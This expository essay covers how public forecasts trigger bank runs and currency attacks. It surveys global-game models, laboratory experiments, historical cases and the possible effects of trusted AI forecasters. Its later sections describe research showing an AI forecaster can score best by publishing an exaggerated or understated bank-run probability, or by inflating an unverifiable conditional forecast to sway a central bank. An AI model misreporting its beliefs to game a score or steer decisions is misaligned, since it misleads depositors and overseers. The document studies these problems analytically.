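The condition comes from the equation for the cutoff, which is Φ⁻¹(s*) = k(s* − z) when c = 0.5. Here z is the forecast, k is the ratio above, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The curve on the left always has a slope of at least √(2π). The straight line on the right has slope k, so it can cross the curve more than once only if k is greater than √(2π). The table gives the solutions for a private error of 0.1.

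| Typical error of the forecast | Cutoff after a forecast of 0.5 | After a forecast of 0.4 | After a forecast of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.15 | 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98 | 0.07, 0.24 or nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

Even the less exact forecast affects whether a peg survives. A peg with a true strength of 0.55 survives after a forecast of 0.5 but falls after a forecast of 0.4. With the more exact forecast, the same peg could survive or fall after either, depending on which cutoff traders expect one another to use. After a forecast of 0.35, only the highest cutoff remains, so traders will break almost any peg they can.

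Traders' private estimates differ, so traders who rely mainly on their own can't easily predict what others will do. If they all rely on the same forecast, they can predict one another much better, so they can all attack or all hold. More precise private information makes traders rely less on the forecast, so the forecast must also be more precise to bring back several equilibria. If the typical private error fell to 0.05, the forecast's error would need to be below about 0.14.

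### When the public signal is a price

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) challenged the assumption that public information stays the same when private information improves. Much public information in a crisis comes from market prices, which reflect what traders know privately. Before Argentina's crisis of 2001–02, for example, investors could watch the forward price of the peso fall steadily.

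In one model of currency attacks, traders first buy and sell an asset whose value depends on the peg's strength, then decide whether to attack. Traders with better private information trade more heavily on it, which makes the price a more accurate signal of the peg's strength. The price's typical error is proportional to the square of the typical error in traders' private information. Suppose a private error of 0.2 gives a price error of 0.4, and the equilibrium is unique. Halving the private error to 0.1 cuts the price error to 0.1, well below the 0.2 now needed for uniqueness. Better private information therefore leads to several equilibria in this model, whereas it favors a single equilibrium when the accuracy of the public forecast is fixed.

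The result depends on how closely the asset's value follows the peg's strength. If other things also affect its value, the price remains a noisy signal no matter how much traders know, and very precise private information can again leave only one equilibrium. But if an attack reduces the asset's value, the price can also have several equilibrium values. Angeletos and Werning obtain similar results when people watch one another's actions instead of a price, as depositors do when they see a line outside a bank.

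Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005) conclude in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* that if high interest rates drive a government to devalue, as in Obstfeld's mechanism, several equilibria can exist almost regardless of how much information the interest rate reveals.

### How much weight people give to public information

Public information can also do harm when there is only one equilibrium. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modeled people who want their choices to be close both to an unknown true value and to other people's choices. Each person has a private estimate of that value, and everyone sees the same public estimate. People give the public estimate more weight than its accuracy justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will choose.

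Suppose that matching others' guesses counts for 75% of each person's payoff, and that the public estimate is one-eighth as precise as each person's private estimate. The most accurate guess would give the public estimate a weight of 1/9, but in equilibrium people give it 1/3. If the average squared error is 1 without the public estimate, publishing it raises the error to 1.33. With a weight of 1/9, the error would fall to 0.89. Each person gains by matching others, but in this model that gain is another person's loss, so society as a whole benefits only from accuracy.

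Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model generally supports publishing. He showed that making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if matching others counts for more than half of the payoff and the public estimate is less than one-eighth as precise as a private one. In the example, a public estimate half as precise as a private one would bring the error back to 1, and an equally precise one would reduce it to 0.68. Whatever weight people put on matching others, publishing an estimate at least as precise as the private ones is better than publishing nothing. Most central banks probably meet this condition because they have large research staffs.

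Neither result settles whether publishing a forecast about a bank is harmful. Depositors who match one another's choices can destroy a sound bank or save it, so coordination can harm or benefit society in ways that the 2002 model leaves out.

### Speculative attacks in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) examined whether public information makes attacks less predictable. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. The students chose between a safe option and a risky one, which represented an attack. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of a session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid a random number of points between 10 and 90 if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise.

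A higher Y meant a weaker currency, so an attack needed fewer students to succeed. In most sessions, it needed nine of the 15 students at Y = 44 and four at Y = 64. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private estimate within 10 points of it. The table gives the average value of Y above which attacks succeeded in these sessions, leaving out students who had played before.

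| Safe payment | Best cutoff for the group if all see Y | Global-game prediction with private estimates | Actual cutoff when all saw Y | Actual cutoff with private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

There was little sign that public information made attacks unpredictable. When everyone saw Y and the safe option paid 20, theory allowed any cutoff from 20 to 76, so groups could have settled on widely different ones. Their cutoffs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, close to the 4.0 points for groups with private estimates. Public information did make attacks slightly more common, lowering the cutoff by about 2.5 points on average, enough to make a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely.

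The global-game prediction was fairly accurate when the safe option paid 20, but about 11 points too high when it paid 50. Students became more cautious when the safe payment was higher, but they still attacked more readily than the theory predicted, perhaps partly because people seldom follow long chains of reasoning about one another's beliefs. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which participants reasoned no more than three steps, so even telling everyone the same number may not create common knowledge in the strict sense.

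These results are weaker evidence about a single crisis, because traders deciding whether to attack a peg do not get as much practice as the groups did. Each group faced 80 situations at each safe payment and saw the outcomes after every ten, so its members could learn what to expect from one another.

### Announcements unrelated to payoffs

In that experiment, the public number affected what students could earn. Other researchers have directly tested whether sunspots, announcements that have no bearing on payoffs, matter. In a 1993 study by Marimon, Spear and Sunder, a square blinked on participants' screens in step with a real change in the economy. Participants still reacted to the square after the real changes stopped.

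In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) set up a market with a high and a low equilibrium price, each of which favored some traders. A public announcement predicted which price would occur. Traders always coordinated on the announcements in a call market, where they submitted bids and offers without seeing one another's. They did so only occasionally in a double auction, where they could watch bids and offers arrive, probably because they had less use for an announcement when they could see what others were doing. For the announcements to work, all the traders also had to understand what they meant.

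In *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, Arifovic and Jiang (2019) conclude from the bank-run game described earlier that announcements have a strong effect only when people are very unsure what others will do. Even then, two of the six groups stopped following the forecasts, after 20 and 26 rounds. Twice before that, a low forecast had failed to come true because withdrawals did not fall far enough. Arifovic and Jiang infer that people keep believing such forecasts only if the forecasts keep coming true.

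Most groups also followed announcements in *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018), where participants ran firms that became more productive when other firms employed more people. Some groups ignored the announcements and settled at a constant high or low level of employment.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Arifovic and Jiang cite a study by Gade and colleagues of politicians' statements between January 2009 and October 2011. Spreads on Greek, Irish and Portuguese bonds were lower when the statements used more positive words and higher when they used more negative ones. But a finance minister's statement may contain real information about a rescue, so this is much weaker evidence of pure coordination than the experiments are.

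An announcement may not have to be fully public to coordinate people. In *The power of sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019) used a two-player game with many equally good equilibria, so the players only had to coordinate on one. Players readily followed a conspicuous public signal, even though it was random. They followed it less when they also received private signals. But when the private signals were very likely to match, players sometimes followed those too, although in theory this was not an equilibrium. Newsletters that most traders in a market receive might therefore coordinate them even if none can be sure what the others have read.

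## What a widely trusted AI forecaster would share with these cases

In the earlier cases, a forecast was most likely to move the outcome when six conditions held. Readers gained more by acting on it if others acted too, and fundamentals were in the vulnerable range. They trusted it and knew that others had read it. They could act before anyone responded effectively, and there was no adequate backstop, such as full deposit insurance or a central bank's unlimited promise. Several entries in the table are judgments based on disputed evidence.

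| Forecast | Pays more if others act | In vulnerable range | Known to be public | Trusted | Outran any answer | Lacked a backstop | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor about Continental Illinois, 1984 | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Earlier collapse |
| Schlesinger's remark on the pound, 1992 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Set the day, perhaps the outcome |
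| BBC report on Northern Rock, 2007 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Slightly earlier run by savers |
| Schumer's letter on IndyMac, 2008 | Yes | Probably too weak | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Earlier closure |
| S&P's downgrade of Greece, 2010 | Yes | Probably too weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Perhaps a worse panic |
| S&P's downgrade of Italy, 2012 | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Little (interest rates fell) |
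| Hindenburg's report on Adani, 2023 | Partly | Probably too strong | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Canceled share sale |
| Tweets about Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Faster run |

The Asian crisis is missing because creditors had no prominent forecast to follow. Continental's creditors could doubt the rumor and still withdraw because they expected others to, so trust seems to matter less than one might expect. Eight famous cases can't show that every condition is necessary, because forecasts that nobody acted on rarely become famous.

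An AI forecaster would not change a bank's loans or its deposit contract, so whether the first two conditions hold depends mainly on what it forecasts. It could affect trust, publicity and speed more.

### Skill, users and trust

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters still beat AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

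Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, explains that "parity" here means the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. It compares the tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

An AI that forecasts ordinary questions well may not do as well on bank runs. To allow for its own effect, a forecaster has to answer conditional questions, such as how likely a bank is to fail if the published forecast is 20%. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. An AI could therefore earn people's trust by forecasting elections and oil prices, then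 misjudge how those people would react to its forecast about a bank.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes a related danger, "wrong-way risk", in which financial firms come to trust AI because it does well at routine tasks, then rely on it in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

A strong record could also lead people to act on a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, distinguishes a recognized oracle with significant influence on the market from an ordinary investment manager, and asks when the oracle's predictions might negate themselves. For example, a trusted warning that a bank will run out of cash next month might lead the bank's owners to raise money this week.

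There is less evidence about who acts on AI forecasts, and much of it comes from firms that sell them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting firm Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. A founder of Mantic, another such firm, thinks AI forecasts already "probably" have a small effect on markets, because some of its customers use them when trading. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites an industry survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used or planned to use AI tools, but this includes tools that do not make forecasts.

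General chatbots are only about six months behind the specialized systems, according to Astral Codex Ten, so ordinary depositors may soon have similar forecasts. These figures don't show how many people would move their savings because an AI warned them to.

### The same answer in many private conversations

Unlike a newspaper, which prints one forecast for all its readers, a chatbot answers each user separately. In Diamond's example of a bank with 100 depositors, 25 need cash, and the other 75 should withdraw only if they expect more than about 56 withdrawals in total. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone who asks that a run is coming. If one of the 75 thinks that 20 of them have asked, she expects at most 45 withdrawals and waits. If she thinks 40 have asked, she expects up to 65 and withdraws.

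Private answers can therefore work like a public announcement if users believe enough others are getting the same answer. They might believe this if one chatbot dominates the market, or a newspaper reports what the chatbot has been telling people. They are less likely to believe it if answers vary. If 40 patient depositors ask but the chatbot warns only three-quarters of them, a user who knows this expects at most 55 withdrawals and waits.

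Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems trained on similar data with similar methods give their users more information in common, even if nobody publishes it. When shared information is precise enough compared with private information, there can again be several equilibria. Fehr and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with closely matched private signals, but their game had only two players, who knew how closely their signals were related.

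A trusted AI could also cause a run without coordination. If it told 60 patient depositors that their bank was insolvent and they all believed it, each might withdraw without thinking about the others. By Shin's account, many of Northern Rock's wholesale lenders left in much the same way.

### Faster runs and automatic backstops

In Danielsson and Uthemann's mathematical model, which they did not test against data, human and AI traders choose whether to run or stay. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run exceeds the financial system's resilience. If traders have only private information and are equally fast, a crisis happens when resilience is below c/b.

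More precise private information makes traders agree more closely about which side of this cutoff they are on, so nearly all of them run or nearly none do, but it does not change the cutoff.

Speed changes the cutoff itself. Suppose human traders who try to run succeed only with probability p, because they are slow, while AI traders always succeed. If μ is the share of AI traders, the cutoff becomes

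(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the cutoff is 0.30 if all the traders are human, 0.40 if half are AI and 0.50 if all are AI. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive if all the traders were human but could fail if half were AI.

The model is about AI that trades, not AI that publishes forecasts. The same software would do both if people let the forecaster that warned them also move their money. Officials would then have even less time to respond than they had at SVB, whose depositors ran in about a day without such software.

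Danielsson and Uthemann recommend central bank lending that starts automatically. If traders know that the central bank will lend once prices have fallen by 10%, they cannot profit from a strategy that needs a fall of 20%. Such a promise could prevent a run, as Draghi's did in 2012, but it could also encourage risky lending, as deposit insurance does. AI might also help a bank or regulator correct a false report within minutes.

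### A simulated run with language-model depositors

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) had a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, play the depositors in a simulation of three banks with 50 depositors each. Two of the banks represented SVB and First Republic, which also failed in 2023, and the third represented a safer regional bank. In each round the model received one depositor's circumstances, including whether the deposit was insured, how the bank was doing, how many people had just withdrawn, and what the depositor's contacts had posted. It then chose whether to withdraw and could also write a post.

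In the run that Rajan and Ruaño report in detail, 30% of SVB's deposits and 40% of First Republic's left, and both banks failed. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, compared with 34.5% for insured ones. (These rates are hard to reconcile with the totals unless they count attempted withdrawals, since the simulation processed no more than 10% of a bank's deposits per round.)

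Rajan and Ruaño also varied the links between the banks across 4,900 simulations. The table shows how often First Republic failed in 20 runs of each version.

| Links between the banks and their depositors | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News of SVB's trouble raises First Republic's perceived risk | 5% |
| Depositors read one another's posts | 5% |
| Some depositors connect the two banks | 20% |
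| Connecting depositors and posts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

The links were much more dangerous together than separately. But Rajan and Ruaño built some of this herding into the simulation. They told the language model in its prompt that depositors are more likely to withdraw if many of their contacts are worried. They also scripted part of SVB's decline and set the share of withdrawals at which each bank would fail. Replacing the language model with a simple formula gave the same general pattern, so the pattern depends little on how the AI reasons.

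The simulation also included something close to a published forecast. Every depositor saw the bank's "probability of default", which rose after heavy withdrawals. For example, if 30% of depositors withdrew in a round, a 5% probability would rise to 8.8%, and everyone would see the new figure in the next round. This feedback was an assumption of the simulation, not a finding.

Fully insured retail customers generally stayed at the banks that failed in 2023, so the simulated customers seem too quick to withdraw. Rajan and Ruaño's comparison with the theory of global games is also mistaken. Under their formula, depositors run only if they estimate the bank's strength at below 0.251. Rajan and Ruaño put SVB's strength at 0.93, so the theory predicts that almost nobody would run, not the more than 99% of depositors they report.

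When a bank became more vulnerable, a language model usually changed its choices in the same direction as people in a laboratory bank run, but its choices varied less. If many depositors followed one chatbot's advice, their decisions might also become more alike.

### Predictions that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a default. The extra cost can cause the default. By contrast, a hospital that expects a patient to need readmission may arrange follow-up care that prevents it.

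Researchers usually test a model on data that its predictions did not affect. For a performative prediction, they instead measure the performative risk

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for its error on an outcome z, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes after people react to its predictions. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 10% of a group will default, which matches past data. The lender responds by raising the group's interest rate, and 16% default. The prediction is now six points too low for the data it helped create. If the model is retrained on that data, the lender may raise rates again, and defaults may rise further.

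Meng and Chen combine this kind of feedback with herding among investors who use AI. In their model, severe losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′. Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is the correlation between their AI systems' signals, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to fundamentals, and λ′ is how much trading moves prices. If β is zero, r is zero, so similar AI systems do not amplify losses without this feedback.

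Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. With these values, severe losses would be 18–54% larger, so a 10% fall would become a fall of 11.8% to 15.4%.

The model implies this range, but nobody has observed such losses. It relies on American regulatory filings from 2013 to 2024, which cover 99.5 million holdings at 10,957 investment managers but do not record which managers used AI. Meng and Chen inferred the share from how similar the managers' holdings had become, which could have other causes, such as more managers tracking the same stock index. They also acknowledge that proving the feedback effect would require an outside event that interrupted AI predictions. Surprisingly, losses in the model grow faster as AI spreads because each trade moves prices less, which would normally make a market more stable.

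One study found that returns at the managers it classed as AI users were about equally spread out in calm and stressful periods. Returns at the other managers were about 40% more spread out under stress. This fits the idea that AI users make similar mistakes together, but the data include few crises.

*AI-based forecasting and market expectations* (Beretta, Dianova and colleagues, 2025) offers a conceptual model in which AI forecasts of monetary policy fulfill themselves, and discusses eight ways central banks could respond. For example, if most investors' AI systems forecast a cut in interest rates next month, investors would buy bonds now, and market interest rates would fall. A central bank that had not planned a cut would then have to make one or risk a sharp fall in bond prices. But it could announce its plans before those expectations took hold.

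### Why an accurate forecaster might exaggerate

A developer might try to keep an AI forecaster honest with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster that reports its true belief. This works if the forecast cannot affect the outcome, but Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that it can fail otherwise.

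One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are therefore 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the expected score is 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)², which gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected score |
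|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that maximized only its score would publish 100%, although it would estimate the chance at 94.6%. Compared with an honest forecast of 90%, it would lose about 0.006 points for exaggerating but gain about 0.078 by making the outcome more predictable. If the middle honest forecast were 40% instead of 60%, the best-scoring forecast would be 0%, and the AI would understate the danger to keep depositors calm.

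An AI forecaster can score better by exaggerating, even when there is only one honest forecast. Suppose that forecast is 60%, and each extra point in the published number raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. The AI would score best by publishing 65%, although the true probability would then be only about 61%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows the limit of the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the penalty for a given error must then be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee such accuracy.

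An activist short seller has a stronger incentive to mislead than an AI forecaster, because the short seller can profit within hours of making a false accusation, whereas the AI has to wait for the outcome and loses points if its forecast is wrong. An AI's owner would have both incentives if it traded on the AI's forecasts before publishing them. The forecasting firm FutureSearch already bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. According to Hindustan Times, its initial $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. These bets are not manipulation, but a firm that bought contracts and then published a forecast to move their price would be doing much the same thing as Andrew Left did.

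Developers also test their AIs on past events, using only data from before each event. No forecast can change an outcome that has already happened, so these tests do not reward exaggeration. The problem would arise if developers selected AIs for their scores on live forecasts that many people acted on.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

None of these four studies of AI and finance documented an AI forecast starting a run or a crash. A skeptic could add that such forecasts will contain little that market prices do not already reflect. If hedge funds buy the best forecasts and trade on them first, a bank's share price may fall long before depositors get a warning from a chatbot.

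Markets do seem to miss some things. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* describes a machine-learning system that, using only information available at the time, avoided predictable mistakes investors made about earnings and share returns between 2005 and 2023. Founders of AI forecasting firms make larger claims in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One says his firm is beating the stock market by 25%, and another says his AI turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times ranks that return as the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but the best results among so many traders owe something to luck. Even if the share price already reflects everything in a forecast, the forecast could alert depositors who don't follow the price.

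Strong institutions usually survive false alarms. Few of the historical American bank runs that began with misinformation ended in failure, and Adani survived Hindenburg's report. But an AI might give the same false warning about many banks at once, which would be harder to survive because banks in trouble have often survived by borrowing from other banks.

Rival forecasters may also contradict one another, as Citadel Securities contradicted Citrini within days. If three chatbots put a bank's chance of failure at 4%, 15% and 40%, depositors cannot easily tell which forecast others will follow. But this disagreement may give less protection against a run than it appears to. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI superforecasters are usually modified versions of leading models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so their forecasts may share the same errors.

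## Publishing, delaying or withholding a forecast that changes its outcome

Central banks and bank supervisors often learn that a bank is in trouble before its depositors do, and then have to decide whether to tell the public. They have usually kept quiet, though some of their secrets have leaked and some rules now require them to publish. An AI forecaster that expected a bank to fail would face the same decision.

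### The borrowers' lists of 1932

In early 1932 the US government set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to banks short of cash and, according to the economist James Butkiewicz, to restore confidence in the banking system. The RFC kept its borrowers' names secret, but on August 22 the Clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly published a partial list, and more lists followed.

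In *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, Anbil (2018) compared banks named on published lists of Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) borrowers with borrowers the lists left out. Depositors withdrew more from the named banks. Both groups had needed help, so the extra withdrawals probably came from the publicity rather than the borrowing. The comparison would mislead if the named banks had been weaker to begin with. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Anbil also reported that the effect on the first banks named faded once later lists named others.

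The lists also changed which banks asked for help. *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) found that banks stopped applying to the RFC after the lists came out, which reduced lending. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) found that only weaker banks with less cash and other liquid assets then used the RFC, while stronger banks went to the Federal Reserve, which still kept borrowers' names secret. Banks had acted on the belief that only weak banks borrowed from the RFC, and this made the belief more accurate.

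Some historians blame the lists for the national banking panic of early 1933, while others blame fears that Franklin Roosevelt would devalue the dollar. Anbil's comparison cannot settle this, because depositors who left a named bank may have moved their money to another bank nearby. But it supports her narrower conclusion that an emergency lender could reduce the stigma of borrowing by never naming its borrowers.

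### Secret loans and confidential ratings

In October 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent to two large British banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland. The loans peaked at £61.6 billion that month, and both banks had repaid them by January 2009. The Bank did not disclose the loans until November 2009. Neither bank suffered a run like Northern Rock's, where news of the rescue leaked before officials announced it. But the government also put capital into both banks that October, so depositors might have stayed even if they had known about the loans.

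In November 2008, shareholders of Lloyds TSB voted to take over HBOS without knowing that it depended on secret emergency loans. Some later sued. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Lloyds should have told them about the loans, but it rejected their claim for compensation.

Delaying publication can protect a borrower and still let the public check what officials did. Since 2010, American law has required the Federal Reserve to name banks that use its discount window, its regular emergency lending facility, about two years after they borrow. The disclosure comes too late to set off a run, but also too late to help depositors avoid a failing bank.

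American supervisors also keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. Publishing Continental Illinois's poor rating in 1983 could have started the run a year early. But secrecy protects supervisors from criticism. Outsiders could not challenge IndyMac's good ratings while the bank was making bad loans.

### Stress tests and scheduled ratings

In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In May 2009 American officials published results for 19 of the largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not, so depositors had little reason to run on the banks that fell short.

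European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the country needed emergency loans, largely because of its banks. A supervisor without the money to rescue a failing bank has a reason to make the test easy, and investors who notice this will stop trusting the results.

A sound bank can suffer when officials declare its rivals sound first. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank, and officials then reopened the sound ones in stages. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) reports that about 11,000 of more than 18,000 banks reopened within three weeks and another 3,000 over the next three months. Deposits grew faster at the banks that reopened first than at equally strong or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks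 later, and the later banks' disadvantage lasted about a decade. The shift in deposits had no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered, so the harm fell mainly on the banks that reopened later.

The European Union has regulated the timing of credit ratings since 2013. Agencies must publish a calendar of their government ratings for the coming year and release them on Fridays after markets close, which gives officials a weekend to respond. For a government that has not asked to be rated, an agency can schedule at most three dates a year. Before these rules, a downgrade could come midweek, as when S&P cut Greece to junk on a Tuesday in April 2010.

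But an agency that publishes on a fixed calendar may have to hold bad news for months until the next date, and everyone knows which evening to watch for it. The agency can depart from its calendar if it explains why, though investors may take this as a sign of an emergency. It must also warn the government at least a full working day before publication, which creates another chance for a leak.

### When accuracy cannot decide

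These officials usually had one set of facts and had to decide when to reveal it. A forecaster of the vulnerable bank described earlier also has to choose between forecasts of 5.3% and 94.7%, and the accuracy of the published forecast will not show whether the choice was good.

Medicine has a similar problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prediction model can lead doctors to harmful decisions and still look accurate afterwards. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients predicted to die early, those patients may die early because they weren't treated.

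### Forecasting a world without the forecast

Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" is an AI that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In a small random share of cases, its operators hide the answer until the outcome is known, and they score the AI only on those cases. The AI therefore cannot raise its score by changing the outcome, which removes the incentive to exaggerate described in the previous section.

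Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer no longer describes the actual world once someone reads it. The vulnerable bank's response curve shows how large the error can be if depositors treat the number as an ordinary forecast.

| Chance of failure if nothing is published | Chance after publishing that number |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% |
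| 30% | 19% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 90% |

The method works well for the calm bank in the first row. If rumors have already raised the chance of failure to 60%, publishing that figure makes failure more likely. The forecaster could label the number "if we had said nothing", but depositors would still have to guess how everyone else would react to it.

Scoring such an AI would also take a long time. If operators hide one forecast in 100, and one bank in 100 fails each year, only about one in 10,000 yearly forecasts would be both hidden and followed by a bank failure. If depositors expect a forecast every Monday, a missing one could frighten them, so the hidden forecasts would not show what happens when nobody expects one.

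### Forecasting under stated conditions

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if someone responds in a particular way. Suppose an AI publishes a 3% chance that a bank will fail this month if the central bank lends to it, and a 60% chance if not. This helps the central bank, which controls whether it lends, but depositors have to guess what it will do. If they think it is equally likely to lend or refuse, they will put the chance of failure at 31.5%, and they may run before it decides.

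In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) imagines an economist who correctly announces that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw. The announcement makes customers more nervous, so withdrawals by 5% are now enough to start a run, and the forecast is wrong. The figures are invented, and an announcement need not move the threshold. In Diamond's example, the tipping point of about 56% follows from the deposit contract, so publishing it would not change it. But depositors who know the tipping point still don't know whether enough others will withdraw to reach it.

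Ortmann contrasts this with a doctor's warning to a patient to live more healthily. The patient alone decides whether to follow the advice, whereas no single depositor decides how many others withdraw.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the central bank lends, nobody learns whether the 60% figure was right. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that forecasters then have no incentive to get that figure right, and might use it to influence the decision. An AI that wanted the central bank to lend could publish 90% instead of 60% without risking its score. The post's remedy is to make forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses.

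Past data can mislead a conditional forecaster too. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* describes seemingly accurate predictions of low risk from pneumonia that mislead hospitals deciding whom to treat first. Similarly, a bank that survived only because the central bank always lent to it may look safe in the records. If the central bank relied on a forecast based on those records and stopped lending, the bank could fail.

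### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes publishing a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The rule must do more than ensure that the set contains the true probability. For the vulnerable bank, 5.3% alone and 94.7% alone both meet that requirement, so the forecaster would still have to choose. A range from 0% to 100% also meets it but would give depositors no information.

Heitzig therefore allows for readers who take only part of the set seriously. Let f(C) be the true probability after the forecaster publishes the set C. The published set must satisfy

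C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Whichever part C′ of the set readers adopt, the resulting probability is then in the set, and the set contains only probabilities that can result this way. By Tarski's theorem, a smallest such set exists, and the forecaster would publish it.

If the forecaster must publish an interval, and depositors never react to an interval more strongly than to every number inside it, the interval for the vulnerable bank runs from the chance of failure with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated revisions would reach from there. If the chance with no forecast is 45%, the forecaster publishes 5.3% to 45%, and if it is 55%, 55% to 94.7%. A small mistake about how nervous depositors already are could therefore turn a fairly reassuring forecast into an alarming one.

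The first interval also leaves out 94.7%, although a forecast of 94.7% would be correct if published. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent value, which here gives 5.3% to 94.7%. This interval treats the possible outcomes evenly, but depositors can infer from its width that their bank is vulnerable to a run, and that could start one.

Neutrality can also lead to a worse outcome than publishing a well-chosen single number. In Heitzig's main example, investors read a forecast of a start-up's chance of success, and a single forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be correct if published. If ambiguity unsettles the founder, as Heitzig assumes, publishing the whole range from 10% to 90% gives the company about a 41% chance of success, while publishing 90% gives it a 90% chance.

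The rule also needs estimates of how people would react to many answers that nobody will publish. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, and he has not tested the method on real forecasts.

### Choosing the better outcome

The forecaster could publish 5.3% because a surviving bank is better than a failed one. The number is correct once depositors believe it, so publishing it would not be a lie. Ortmann objects to forecasters making such choices secretly, which he calls "performative paternalism". They take a decision that may belong to someone else, present an avoidable outcome as a fact, and may impose a result that others do not want.

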